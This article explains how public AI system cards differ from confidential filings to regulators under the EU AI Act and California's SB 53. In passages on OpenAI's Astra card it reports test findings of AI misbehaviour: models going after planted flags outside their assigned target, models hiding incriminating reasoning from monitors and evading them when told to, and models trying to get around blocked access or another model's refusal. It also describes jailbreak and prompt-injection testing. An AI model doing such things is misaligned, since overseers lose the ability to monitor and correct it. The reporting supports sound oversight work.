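# Confidential regulator documentation and public system cards for frontier AI models

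## What are system cards and confidential regulatory filings?

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a model, describing what the model can do, which safety tests the developer ran and which safeguards it added. Some companies call it a model card. A confidential filing is a document that a developer gives a regulator under a legal duty or a commitment, and that the regulator must keep from the public. The developers of the most capable models now write both, sometimes about the same model. People who study AI oversight disagree about whether it helps to publish one document and limit the other to a few officials.

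### From model cards to system cards

System cards descend from the much shorter model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers attach a record of one or two pages to each trained model they release. The group, most of them at Google, presented the idea at a conference in January 2019. They were worried about bias rather than catastrophe. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and her later work with other researchers showed that computer vision systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Buyers could not have learned this from the companies' documentation, which contained very little about performance, if it existed at all. The proposed card therefore centers on separate test results for different groups of people. Its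 nine sections run from basic details and intended use to ethical considerations and caveats.

Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for engineers, policymakers and people affected by a model, who might use a card to pursue remedies. They did not require companies to "reveal proprietary training techniques", and they conceded that details of the training data might be impossible to provide in practice. Public documentation was therefore partial by design from the start, years before the laws under which companies now send other documents to regulators.

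OpenAI called the document it published with GPT-4 in March 2023 a system card, and Anthropic uses the same name. The word "system" fits because people use a model together with filters, monitors and access rules, and the same model can carry different risks under different rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, covers a single model in two configurations. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

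### What a 2026 card contains

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, is a fair specimen. Its main parts include:

- a change log, with six entries by the end of September;
- a safety overview in seven points, the first of which is that Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in OpenAI's own risk policy, the Preparedness Framework;
- two short paragraphs on the training data and method;
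- an account of the controls on Astra's use inside OpenAI;
- tests of how the model handles harmful requests, with separate results for users under 18;
- robustness tests against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) and prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads);
- scores on health questions and simulated mental-health conversations;
- rates of hallucination, meaning false statements that the model presents as fact;
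- alignment tests, which measure whether the model keeps to what its developer and users intend.

One of the alignment tests shows the level of detail. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, an academic hacking benchmark in which a model proves a successful break-in by retrieving a hidden "flag". It then planted a second flag in the surrounding test machinery, outside the assigned target, so a model that goes after it is cheating. At maximum reasoning effort, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the planted flags 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI adds that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use, because the test involves only two planted services and an unusual kind of task.

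The card also includes unflattering findings. Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and less often puts incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. These disclosures suggest that public cards are more than advertising. But OpenAI chose the tests and reported the rates, and readers learn little about the training data except that the datasets were "diverse" and that OpenAI filtered them.

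Developers correct cards in public. On September 22, OpenAI revised Astra's health scores because it had misconfigured the original evaluation. The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 mostly lists trivial corrections, such as changing a score from 70.7% to 70.6%, but one entry changes the wording of a commitment from "all future models" above a certain capability to "all future frontier models". Anthropic says the new wording matches its original commitment. Readers can check this against the earlier card.

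No standard sets what a card must cover, and companies' cards differ widely. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, compared documents from five leading developers. Google covered training data and architecture in detail, xAI concentrated on refusals and misuse, and Meta wrote at length about environmental footprint. OpenAI had the most extensive safety evaluations, including tests by several outside organizations, while Anthropic covered the behavior of the system as a whole in the most depth. The researchers counted 947 different section names across these documents and 100 more cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of those names. They also scored the documentation of 50 models for completeness, but those scores deserve less weight because language models did the grading and checked only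 whether a topic was covered in detail, not whether the claims about it were true.

### The two laws

The EU AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes such risk above 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model should not be classified as having systemic risk. Developers must keep technical documentation,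 with contents listed in Annex XI, for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. They can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Act allows the Commission to enforce them with fines from August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models into compliance if they were on the market before the duties began.

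Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", those who have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These companies must publish a frontier AI framework that sets out how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and must send confidential summaries about models they use internally to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

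The EU and California set different thresholds, so a model that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train falls in the EU's heavier category but outside SB 53. Under SB 53, a start-up with little revenue and a model above 10^26 operations must publish a basic report at launch and report any critical safety incident to the state, but it does not have to submit summaries of internal use.

SB 53 turns on its definition of catastrophic risk, which is narrower than the phrase suggests. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the developer's work with the model must materially contribute to one of two outcomes: an incident that kills or seriously injures over 50 people, or property damage above $1 billion. The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

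- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or acts without such oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

California's statutory definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model caused in combination with other software without materially contributing to it. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. On a plain reading, ten thousand unconnected small frauds would also be excluded, because no single incident reaches the threshold. Much of the Astra card (the health scores, the hallucination rates, most of the tests for teenage users)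 therefore has nothing to do with catastrophic risk as the statute defines it. The EU's definition of systemic risk is broader and includes negative effects on public health, fundamental rights and society.

A trade secret, in general American usage, is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A recipe for training a model is an obvious candidate. SB 53 does not define the term, even though trade secrecy is one of the grounds on which a developer may black out parts of a document that the law requires it to publish.

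### How a confidential filing differs from a card

Anyone can read a system card. Under SB 53, however, Cal OES must limit access to reports on internal use to staff with "a specific need to know". In the EU, the developer gives the technical documentation to the AI Office when the Office asks for it, so the documentation can be complete and up to date without any official having read it. National authorities that need information from it must go through the Office.

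System cards began as voluntary publications, and in 2025 Mamirov and colleagues still described AI transparency as "largely voluntary". SB 53 now requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or substantially modifies an existing one. A system card counts as that report if it contains the required information, but the requirements are modest, and companies still choose to include most of what appears in a long card. The EU requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, but the European Commission does not list a system card among their duties. The law, or a commitment the developer has made, determines what a confidential filing must contain.

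Similar penalties can apply to false statements in system cards and in confidential filings. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements, public or confidential, about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Only the Attorney General can sue, and a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A rival laboratory or an academic with access to the model can rerun a test and report a wrong number in a system card, but someone at the agency has to catch the same error in a confidential summary, or an employee of the company has to report it.

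The two kinds of document differ most in whether outsiders can quote them. Commentators review each new system card and publish their own verdicts. In *GPT 5.5*, a post about that model's card, the blogger thezvi judged the model unlikely to pose big new risks, and anyone who disagrees can cite the same card in response. Nobody outside government can do this with a summary held by Cal OES, because SB 53 exempts these summaries from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request state documents. The California Legislature explained in the statute that such reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

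### Candor or checkable evidence

The main argument for confidential filings is that developers have less reason to withhold information from a regulator than from the public. Competitors could copy methods described in a public card, attackers could exploit weaknesses it reveals, and lawyers could search it for admissions. A developer might therefore describe a specific weakness to a regulator but include only a general sentence about safeguards in its public card. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) give this argument some support in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing an earlier AI bill. They write that developers can disclose sensitive commercial information to government at little risk, provided the government keeps it secure. This supports the claim that confidential filings can be safe, but it isn't evidence that companies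 will be more honest in them.

In the same report, Bommasani and colleagues conclude that policy should often prioritize public disclosure, because citizens, journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to identify a technology's harms and government has limited resources. They cite the oil industry, where ExxonMobil's researchers modeled global warming with considerable accuracy while the company publicly presented the science as uncertain. The example shows how much a company's internal and public accounts can differ when no outsider can compare them. It does not show that a confidential filing would have failed, because the energy companies had not fully shared what they knew with policymakers either.

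Both sides could be partly right. A developer might tell a regulator more than it tells anyone else, and outsiders might lose the ability to check whether what it said was true. The disagreement is then about how much more candid confidentiality makes developers, and whether regulators can do the checking that outsiders no longer can.

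## Who receives which information under the EU AI Act?

The European Union's *Art. 53 AI Act Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* requires different information for three audiences. A provider, meaning the company that puts a model on the EU market under its own name, must keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office and national authorities. It must give a shorter set of information to downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own AI systems. For the public, it must publish a summary of the model's training content.

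The first revision of the Act left this division unchanged. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law meant to simplify the rules, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The adopted text, published by the Council of the EU (2026), amends Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them, so Article 53 keeps its 2024 wording.

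### The AI Office and national authorities

Under *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), the AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request for technical documentation, and it can request only items that are "strictly necessary" for its tasks at that moment. A similar test applies when the Office asks on behalf of a national authority. The Code's main example is an authority checking a high-risk AI system (one that the Act regulates strictly because of its use, such as screening job applicants) that one company built on another company's model. An authority investigating a recruitment tool could probably justify asking how the model's developer checked its training data for bias, but it would have more trouble justifying a question about the energy used in training.

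The test protects companies against speculative requests, but it also requires officials to have a fairly good idea of what they are looking for before they ask. Two other commitments help them. Signatories must supply information beyond the standard documentation if the Office needs it for its tasks, and they must keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model went on the market. An official investigating an accident in 2030 could therefore find out what the company had documented in 2026.

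The Omnibus removes the need for some national authorities' requests for model documentation. It makes the AI Office the only supervisor of most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, also developed the underlying model. The exceptions include some systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. If OpenAI builds a chatbot on its own model, the AI Office will normally supervise both the chatbot and the model. National authorities will mostly need a model's documentation when the product built on it comes from a different company.

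Providers of a free and open-source model do not have to prepare documentation for authorities or downstream providers if the model's weights, architecture and usage information are public and the model does not have systemic risk. The European Commission adds that the license must allow people to use and modify the model without monetization. These providers must still publish the training summary.

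### Downstream providers

Downstream providers should receive their information without having to ask. The European Union's *Annex XII* sets the minimum:

- the tasks the model is for and the kinds of AI system it can go into;
- the acceptable use policy;
- the release date and methods of distribution;
- how the model interacts with outside hardware and software, and the relevant software versions;
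- the architecture and number of parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training);
- the type, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- the license;
- the instructions, infrastructure and tools that integration requires;
- the type and origin of the data for training, testing and validation, and how the provider curated it.

The list contains no safety test results, error rates or known weaknesses. But it is only a minimum, and Article 53 also requires the information to give downstream providers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. A downstream provider could therefore argue that it needs more. Under the Code, it can request additional information that it needs to understand the model for its own product or to comply with the Act. Signatories must provide this information within 14 days of the request, except in exceptional circumstances.

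A company building a tutoring app can easily justify asking the model's developer how the model behaves with children. It would struggle to justify asking about tests related to biological weapons, because it can build the app without knowing the results. The developer can also claim trade secrecy, and it is the first to decide both whether the company needs the information and whether the information is a trade secret.

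Builders of high-risk systems have a stronger claim to information. Article 25(4), which the Omnibus rewrote, requires them to have a written agreement with their model's supplier that specifies the information, technical access and other help the builders need to meet their own obligations. This agreement could easily go beyond Annex XII. However, the Omnibus also postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, which Lewis Silkin calls the most consequential change in the law, so companies have less reason to negotiate these terms soon.

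### The public

The public gets the training summary. Under the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, it should list the main data collections used to train the model, such as large databases or archives, and describe the other sources in narrative form. The Commission links the summary to copyright and other intellectual property rights. A newspaper might use it to find out whether a developer trained on an archive containing its articles, but it would not show whether the model can write malware. Article 53 does not require any public document about a model's safety.

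For most models, the Code adds almost nothing to this. It encourages signatories to consider publishing some or all of their documentation, but Measure 1.2 requires them to publish only contact information, so that the AI Office and downstream providers know where to send requests.

### The Model Documentation Form

Signatories can record the required information in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which marks each item for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. There is no box for the public. The main items divide as follows:

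- All three recipients: the names of the provider and the model, the release dates, any earlier model it builds on, a general description of the architecture, the types of input and output, the acceptable use policy, the intended uses, the kinds of AI system it suits, and the type, origin and curation of the data.
- The AI Office and national authorities: evidence that the model is authentic, its main design specifications, the training method and the reasons for key choices, how the company obtained and selected its data, the scope of the data, checks for unsuitable sources and for bias, and figures on energy and computation.
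- Downstream providers: the technical means, hardware and software they need for integration.

There are some smaller oddities. National authorities, for instance, do not get the maximum size of inputs and outputs, although downstream providers do. For four facts, the Form also varies the precision by recipient:

| Fact | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
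| Number of parameters | At least two significant figures | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges |
| Amount of data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | Not included |
| Length of training | Days elapsed and days of chip time | One of four ranges | Not included |
| Computation used for training | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Not included |

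The first row is hard to reconcile with the Act. Annex XII entitles downstream providers to the "number of parameters", but the Form gives them only a range. A downstream provider could reasonably argue that it is entitled to the exact figure. In the Form's defence, Article 53 makes this information subject to trade secret protection, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate. However, the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

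The Form also recommends only 20 words on the architecture and 400 on the training process, and it has no item for tests of dangerous capabilities. Article 53 does require the technical documentation to include evaluation results, but the Code covers those for models with systemic risk in a separate chapter on safety and security. A company could complete the Form and tell the AI Office less about safety than it tells the public in its system card.

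### The Model Report and its public summary

Signatories deliver the safety information in the Model Report without waiting for a request, but only for models with systemic risk. In a statement reproduced on *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial site by one of the vice-chairs, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter said they assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would have such models.

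Under Measure 7.7, a signatory must give the AI Office access to the report by the time it places the model on the market. It may redact only what national security laws require. An American developer, for example, might have to remove classified details from a test of nuclear-weapons knowledge. The signatory must send any update within five business days of approving it internally. For its most capable models, it must also provide an updated report at least every six months, unless one of several exceptions applies, such as when the model's capabilities and behavior have not changed.

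A signatory may deliver the report up to 15 business days (three weeks) after the deadline if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and the signatory sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must explain why the company judged the risks acceptable and whether the model changes the wider risk landscape, but it does not have to include the test results. A developer using this option could put a model on sale and publish a system card on the same day, while the AI Office waited up to three weeks for the full evaluations and might know no more about the tests than any reader of the card.

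The Commission's AI Office also promised that, until August 2026, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith, rather than as having broken the Code. Some early Model Reports may therefore have been late or incomplete without any consequence.

Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, a condition that does not apply to the confidential version. The summary must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level. Companies remove anything that would undermine those safeguards, as well as sensitive commercial information. They do not need to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer", which roughly means it poses no more risk than a reference model already judged safe.

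The measure does not specify who decides whether publication is "necessary", so the company will decide first. It could argue that publishing a summary does nothing more to manage the risk once the AI Office has the complete report. The opposite argument is that outside researchers find errors and risks that the company and the Office miss, so publication is nearly always necessary. The Code supports this second argument to some extent, because its recitals call for interpreting every measure in light of the aim to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and for engaging academia and civil society. But "if and insofar as" would be a strange way to write a duty that nearly always applies. Most likely, companies that already publish long system cards will continue to do so, and a company that wants to publish very little can cite that wording.

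### What the confidentiality rules forbid

Article 53(7) applies the confidentiality rules in Article 78 to all information obtained under Article 53, including trade secrets. According to the Code, recipients must respect intellectual property and confidential business information, and protect what they receive with adequate cybersecurity. The Code also states that Article 78 covers information sent under its safety chapter, including the Model Report.

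These confidentiality rules apply to downstream providers as well as officials. Article 53(7) covers the information that downstream providers obtain, and the Code applies the same safeguards to disclosures made to them. A start-up that finds something alarming in the documentation therefore cannot freely publish it.

Article 78, as adopted in 2024, has several exceptions. Authorities may exchange information with each other and issue warnings, and companies and officials must provide information where national criminal law requires it. The Commission and member states may share confidential material with regulators outside the EU under agreements that adequately protect it. The protection of trade secrets also does not apply in the cases listed in Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive, which include revealing wrongdoing to protect the general public interest. These exceptions help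 officials and perhaps whistleblowers, but they give researchers no right to see the files.

The developer may still publish its own information, and Measure 7.7 allows it to deliver the Model Report through a publicly accessible link. If a safety finding reaches only the AI Office, it is usually because the developer chose not to publish it.

### Who has signed the Code

Most of the large Western developers have signed the Code. In early September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Euronews (2025) had reported 26 companies at the start of August 2025, and the Commission listed 28 in April 2026. Eight names left the list between April and September and one joined, but none of the eight was a leading developer.

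xAI, Elon Musk's company, signed only the safety and security chapter. It has therefore committed itself to Model Reports, but it must show in some other way that it meets the Act's obligations on documentation and copyright. Meta signed nothing. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, objected to legal uncertainties and to "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* reported. TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was on the original list, and well-known Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba were still missing in September 2026.

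Companies that don't sign the Code of Practice are still bound by the Act. Meta must give the AI Office technical documentation on request, and it must give downstream providers the Annex XII information unless the open-source exemption applies. It must also publish a training summary. Under Article 53(4), it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. It loses the legal certainty that signatories have, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) pointed out.

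A non-signatory avoids the duties that exist only in the Code. It has not committed to deliver an unredacted Model Report at launch, answer downstream providers within 14 days or publish a safety summary. The Commission might demand something equivalent before accepting the provider's alternative means of compliance as adequate, but the Act does not specify what.

### Two facts, three audiences

Suppose a company that has signed the whole Code releases a model with systemic risk and 2.4 trillion parameters, but does not publish the parameter count. The AI Office can get the exact count by requesting that item of the Form. It may not learn the count otherwise, because the Model Report requires only a high-level description of the architecture. A national authority that obtains the item through the Office sees "more than 1 trillion", the highest of the eight ranges. Downstream providers see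 the same range, which would also apply to a model with 20 trillion parameters, and the public receives neither the exact count nor the range.

Suppose the company also tests whether the model can help people without training in biology plan dangerous work with a virus, and 10% produce a workable plan unaided, compared with 35% using the model (invented figures). The AI Office should receive the result in the Model Report at launch, or up to three weeks later, with a description of how the company ran and scored the test and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs. The Form has no box for such a result, and a national authority would have to show that it strictly needs the information.

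A downstream provider does not receive the result automatically either. A company that sells software to biology laboratories might obtain it on request, because the model's limits in biology directly affect that software, but a company that sells a travel assistant probably would not.

The public might read that the company found an increased biological risk and considers it acceptable with the safeguards in place. A high-level description does not have to include the 10% and 35% figures, and the company could remove them if they would weaken its safeguards or reveal commercially sensitive information. It could also decide that no summary is necessary. If the company had not signed the Code, the result would stay in its technical documentation until the AI Office asked for it.

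## What does the AI Office get that system cards leave out?

Only the companies and the AI Office can compare a Model Report with a system card, because the reports are confidential. But anyone can compare what companies publish with what the AI Act and the Code of Practice require them to hand over. Public cards cover most of the required subjects in some form, but not always in the required depth. Companies publish a good deal about how their models did on safety tests and very little about how they built them.

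Stelling, Yang and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025). They searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and model cards, for passages relevant to the safety and security measures in the Code's third draft. For most measures, they found passages from at least five companies. They did not assess legal compliance, and a relevant passage may not supply everything a measure requires. Their result is good evidence that the draft covered familiar subjects, but weak evidence of how much companies disclosed about each one.

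### What the confidential documents contain

Annex XI of the AI Act lists the contents of the technical documentation. Its first section applies to every general-purpose model. It begins with a general description much like the one downstream providers receive, including the architecture and the number of parameters, and then requires a detailed account of the model's development:

- the design of the model and of its training, with the methods, the key choices, the reasons and assumptions behind them, and what the model is designed to optimize for;
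- the data for training, testing and validation, including its type, origin, amount and main characteristics, how the company obtained, selected and cleaned it, and how it checked for unsuitable sources and bias;
- the computation used for training, the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption.

The annex's second section, which applies only to models with systemic risk, also requires detailed descriptions of evaluations and their results, adversarial testing, adaptations such as fine-tuning, and how the system's software components fit together.

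Measure 10.1 of the Code, as Zacherl reproduces it, covers this second section. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its evaluations, its safety mitigations and its integration into AI systems, and give them to the Office on request. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment, but need not gather those records in one place until asked.

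The Model Report is where a company makes its case for releasing the model. Measures 7.1 to 7.5 require:

- a description of the model, its versions and its expected uses, and of the principles the company intends it to follow, including the system prompt (the standing instructions the company gives it);
- a detailed justification for accepting the systemic risks, the safety margins, the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, and an account of how the company decided to proceed;
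- the risk analysis, all relevant evaluation results with random samples, the safety and security measures, and a high-level plan for the next six months;
- available reports from outside evaluators, or a justification for not using any;
- information about whether the model materially changes the wider risk landscape, for example through a new architecture or training technique.

Smaller companies may give less detail. Any company may refer to information it has already given the Office instead of repeating it.

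### The public counterpart

Cards from three developers in the second half of 2026 show how much of this reaches the public. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is long and detailed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) relies heavily on the cards of earlier Gemini models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, published on July 24, is relevant here mainly for how Anthropic justifies accepting the model's risks.

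The table compares the first two with the confidential documents. For Astra, "absent" means the item is not in the card's section on data and training, where a reader would expect to find it.

| Item | What the AI Office can get | What the cards contain |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and size | Detailed architecture, number of parameters | Astra: absent. Gemini: partly published, through older cards |
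| Design choices and training method | Methods, key choices and the reasons for them | Partly published. Astra: reinforcement learning and some safety training. Gemini: "algorithmic improvements" |
| Data | Origin, selection, curation, amount | Partly published. Astra: "diverse datasets" and filtering. Gemini: through older cards |
| Compute and energy | Operations, training time, energy | Astra: absent. Gemini: partly published (type of chip) |
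| Reasons for accepting the risk | Full justification, safety margins, conditions for failure | Partly published, often as a comparison with another model |
| Evaluation results | All results relevant to systemic risk | Partly published. Astra: extensive. Gemini: "some" internal safety results |
| Samples of inputs and outputs | At least five random samples per evaluation | Partly published. Astra: examples that OpenAI selected |
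| Security | Intended attackers, all protections, how they meet the goal | Partly published. Astra: encryption, access controls, isolation |
| Next six months | Development techniques, expected changes, new safeguards | Partly published. Astra: plans for safety research |
| Changes to the risk landscape | New techniques, effects on safeguards | Partly published. Astra: the model's reasoning is harder to monitor |

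### Architecture and training

OpenAI covers Astra's data and training in a few sentences, beginning with "Like OpenAI's other models". It explains that its reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and that they generate long reasoning before answering. Most of this also describes several of its earlier models. Annex XI requires the company to document the choices it made for Astra in particular and the reasons for them.

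OpenAI is more forthcoming about safety training. Elsewhere in the card, it says it trains Astra against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that searches for prompts the model will wrongly obey. Half the prompts in the fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so Astra could not do well on those prompts by memorizing familiar attacks. OpenAI also built its rules for users under 18 into post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from its main body of data. It penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions during training, but it did not build training exercises to match the planted-flag test described earlier.

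This contrast is the best evidence that competition explains the gap. A rival gains little from learning that OpenAI penalizes cheating, but it could save months of work if it knew which design choices had made Astra more capable. Mamirov and colleagues give the same motive, writing that details of training methods, data sources or architecture can expose a competitive advantage, but they do not test this claim. The parameter ranges in the Model Documentation Form also suggest that competition explains the gap.

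Security is a weaker explanation. Knowing a model's parameter count does little to help a thief steal its weights. There is a security argument for withholding training techniques that could help a malicious developer build a dangerous model, but it does not extend to every design choice. Embarrassment also seems an unlikely reason to withhold a parameter count.

Another problem is that Google's cards send readers to earlier cards for some information. For the architecture of Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google DeepMind refers readers to *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), which refers them to *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. That card refers them to *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), which refers them to *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*. For information on training data, *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card. The six cards date from November 18, 2025 to September 2, 2026, according to Google DeepMind's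 index, *Model cards*.

There is an innocent reason for this, since each model builds on the previous one and repeating the same description six times would help nobody. Google also says that the card the later ones refer back to, *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), includes more essential information than earlier cards did. But readers can learn very little from the cards about what changed between versions. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google DeepMind describes the change as "algorithmic improvements to its core reasoning foundation", which is too vague to identify what was changed.

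The AI Office might also have to trace information through earlier reports, because the Code permits references to them. Unlike Google's readers, though, it can ask for a detailed description of the current model.

### Data, compute and energy

Google's referrals to older cards are least satisfactory for data. Google DeepMind gives Gemini 3.6 Flash's knowledge cutoff as March 2026, so the Gemini 3 Pro card, published in November 2025, cannot describe some of the material the model learned from. OpenAI gives one specific purpose for filtering Astra's data, which is to reduce personal information, but does not say where the data came from.

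Competition could also explain this, since a well-chosen dataset is valuable and rivals could copy the selection. Legal exposure seems at least as likely. Naming sources makes it easier for copyright owners to sue, and describing how the sources were screened invites questions about what the screening missed. Neither company gives a reason in these passages, so outsiders can't tell how much each motive matters. The public training summary required by the AI Act should narrow this gap somewhat, but it doesn't cover everything in Annex XI.

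Google DeepMind reports that it trained Gemini 3 Flash on its own chips, called TPUs, and explains why such chips suit the work. OpenAI's section on data and training includes no figures for computation, training time or energy. These omissions matter because a reader who doesn't know the number of operations cannot check which of the EU's legal categories a model belongs to. Competition is again the most likely reason, since rivals could use the amount of computation to help estimate what a model cost and how efficiently its developer trained it. Embarrassment might be part of the reason for omitting energy figures, but the cards contain no direct evidence of this.

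### Why the company accepted the risk

In its safety overview, OpenAI defends Astra largely by comparing it with GPT-5.6 Sol. It says Astra is more robust to jailbreaks, handles risky conversations more safely and is better aligned. In a simulation using more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behavior.

That is an improvement, but it does not settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Astra is the first model that OpenAI rates as Critical for cyber capability, and a model that misbehaves half as often could still do more damage overall if each failure were more than twice as harmful. To show that the risk is acceptable, a company has to state how much risk it will tolerate and demonstrate that the model stays below that level. Measure 7.2 calls for that argument, with a safety margin for problems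 such as tests that failed to reveal everything the model can do.

Anthropic also argues by comparison in the Opus 5 card. It says that Opus 5 is "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, which it had assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 shows no new concerning alignment properties. This argument is stronger than OpenAI's because it covers both capabilities and behavior. But it depends on the Fable 5 assessment being right, and readers have to look for the evidence in another card.

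The Code's "similarly safe or safer" category allows the same kind of shortcut. To use it, a company must justify to the AI Office why the reference model qualifies as safe and how the new model meets the criteria for comparison. If the original assessment was wrong, the AI Office at least has the company's reasoning.

Google DeepMind publishes its full evaluation results and mitigation plans in separate safety reports and summarizes them in its cards. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company explains how it looked for scenarios in which the model could help someone cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It used public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own judgment, and it calls the resulting estimates of harm "highly uncertain". The AI Office should receive each signatory's risk estimates, but they may be no more precise than these,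 because the Code accepts a single word such as "moderate" as an estimate.

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, dated June 2026, compares older cards from OpenAI and Anthropic with documents from Google and Meta. It proposes a useful test of whether an outsider can follow the argument from a measured behavior to a safety claim, then to the safeguards, and then to the remaining risk. If a step is missing, readers get a summary of the company's judgment and "only partial traceability to the decision record". Astra's overview easily passes the early steps, since it describes several measured behaviors and the safeguards that respond to them, but it does not state how much risk may remain or what would make OpenAI reverse its decision.

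Embarrassment and legal exposure probably explain more of this gap than competition does. If a company published the conditions under which its safety argument fails, journalists could check whether any had occurred, and a plaintiff's lawyer might use the list as evidence. The list would not help rivals build a better model. Security justifies some removals, since attackers could learn what to try from a condition like "attackers learn to split a request across several accounts." None of the three companies explains the omission in these passages, so this explanation is inferred from who would benefit from the information.

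### Test results and samples

Public cards match the Model Report most closely on evaluation results. In one new test of Astra, the model is blocked during office work, for example by an error denying it access to a file. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the restriction in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In another test, a second AI model has just refused it permission for an action. Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, usually by repeating nearly the same command, and Astra never did. OpenAI built both tests after it finished training Astra.

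The card also includes tests by Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Gray Swan tried 1,810 prompt injections on the models. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra. The Model Report probably contains many of the same numbers.

The official should also see results that the company left out of its card. In its card for Gemini 3.6 Flash, Google DeepMind says it is reporting results from "some of the internal safety evaluations". Measure 7.3 requires all results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, along with how the company ran and scored the tests, how hard it tried to bring out the model's abilities, and, where applicable, how the scores compare with human performance. It also requires a comparison of the risks with the safeguards in place and with the model's capabilities fully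 drawn out. A company's internal safety evaluations may include tests unrelated to systemic risk, so they need not match the evaluations covered by Measure 7.3. But a company that publishes only some of its results chooses which ones the public sees.

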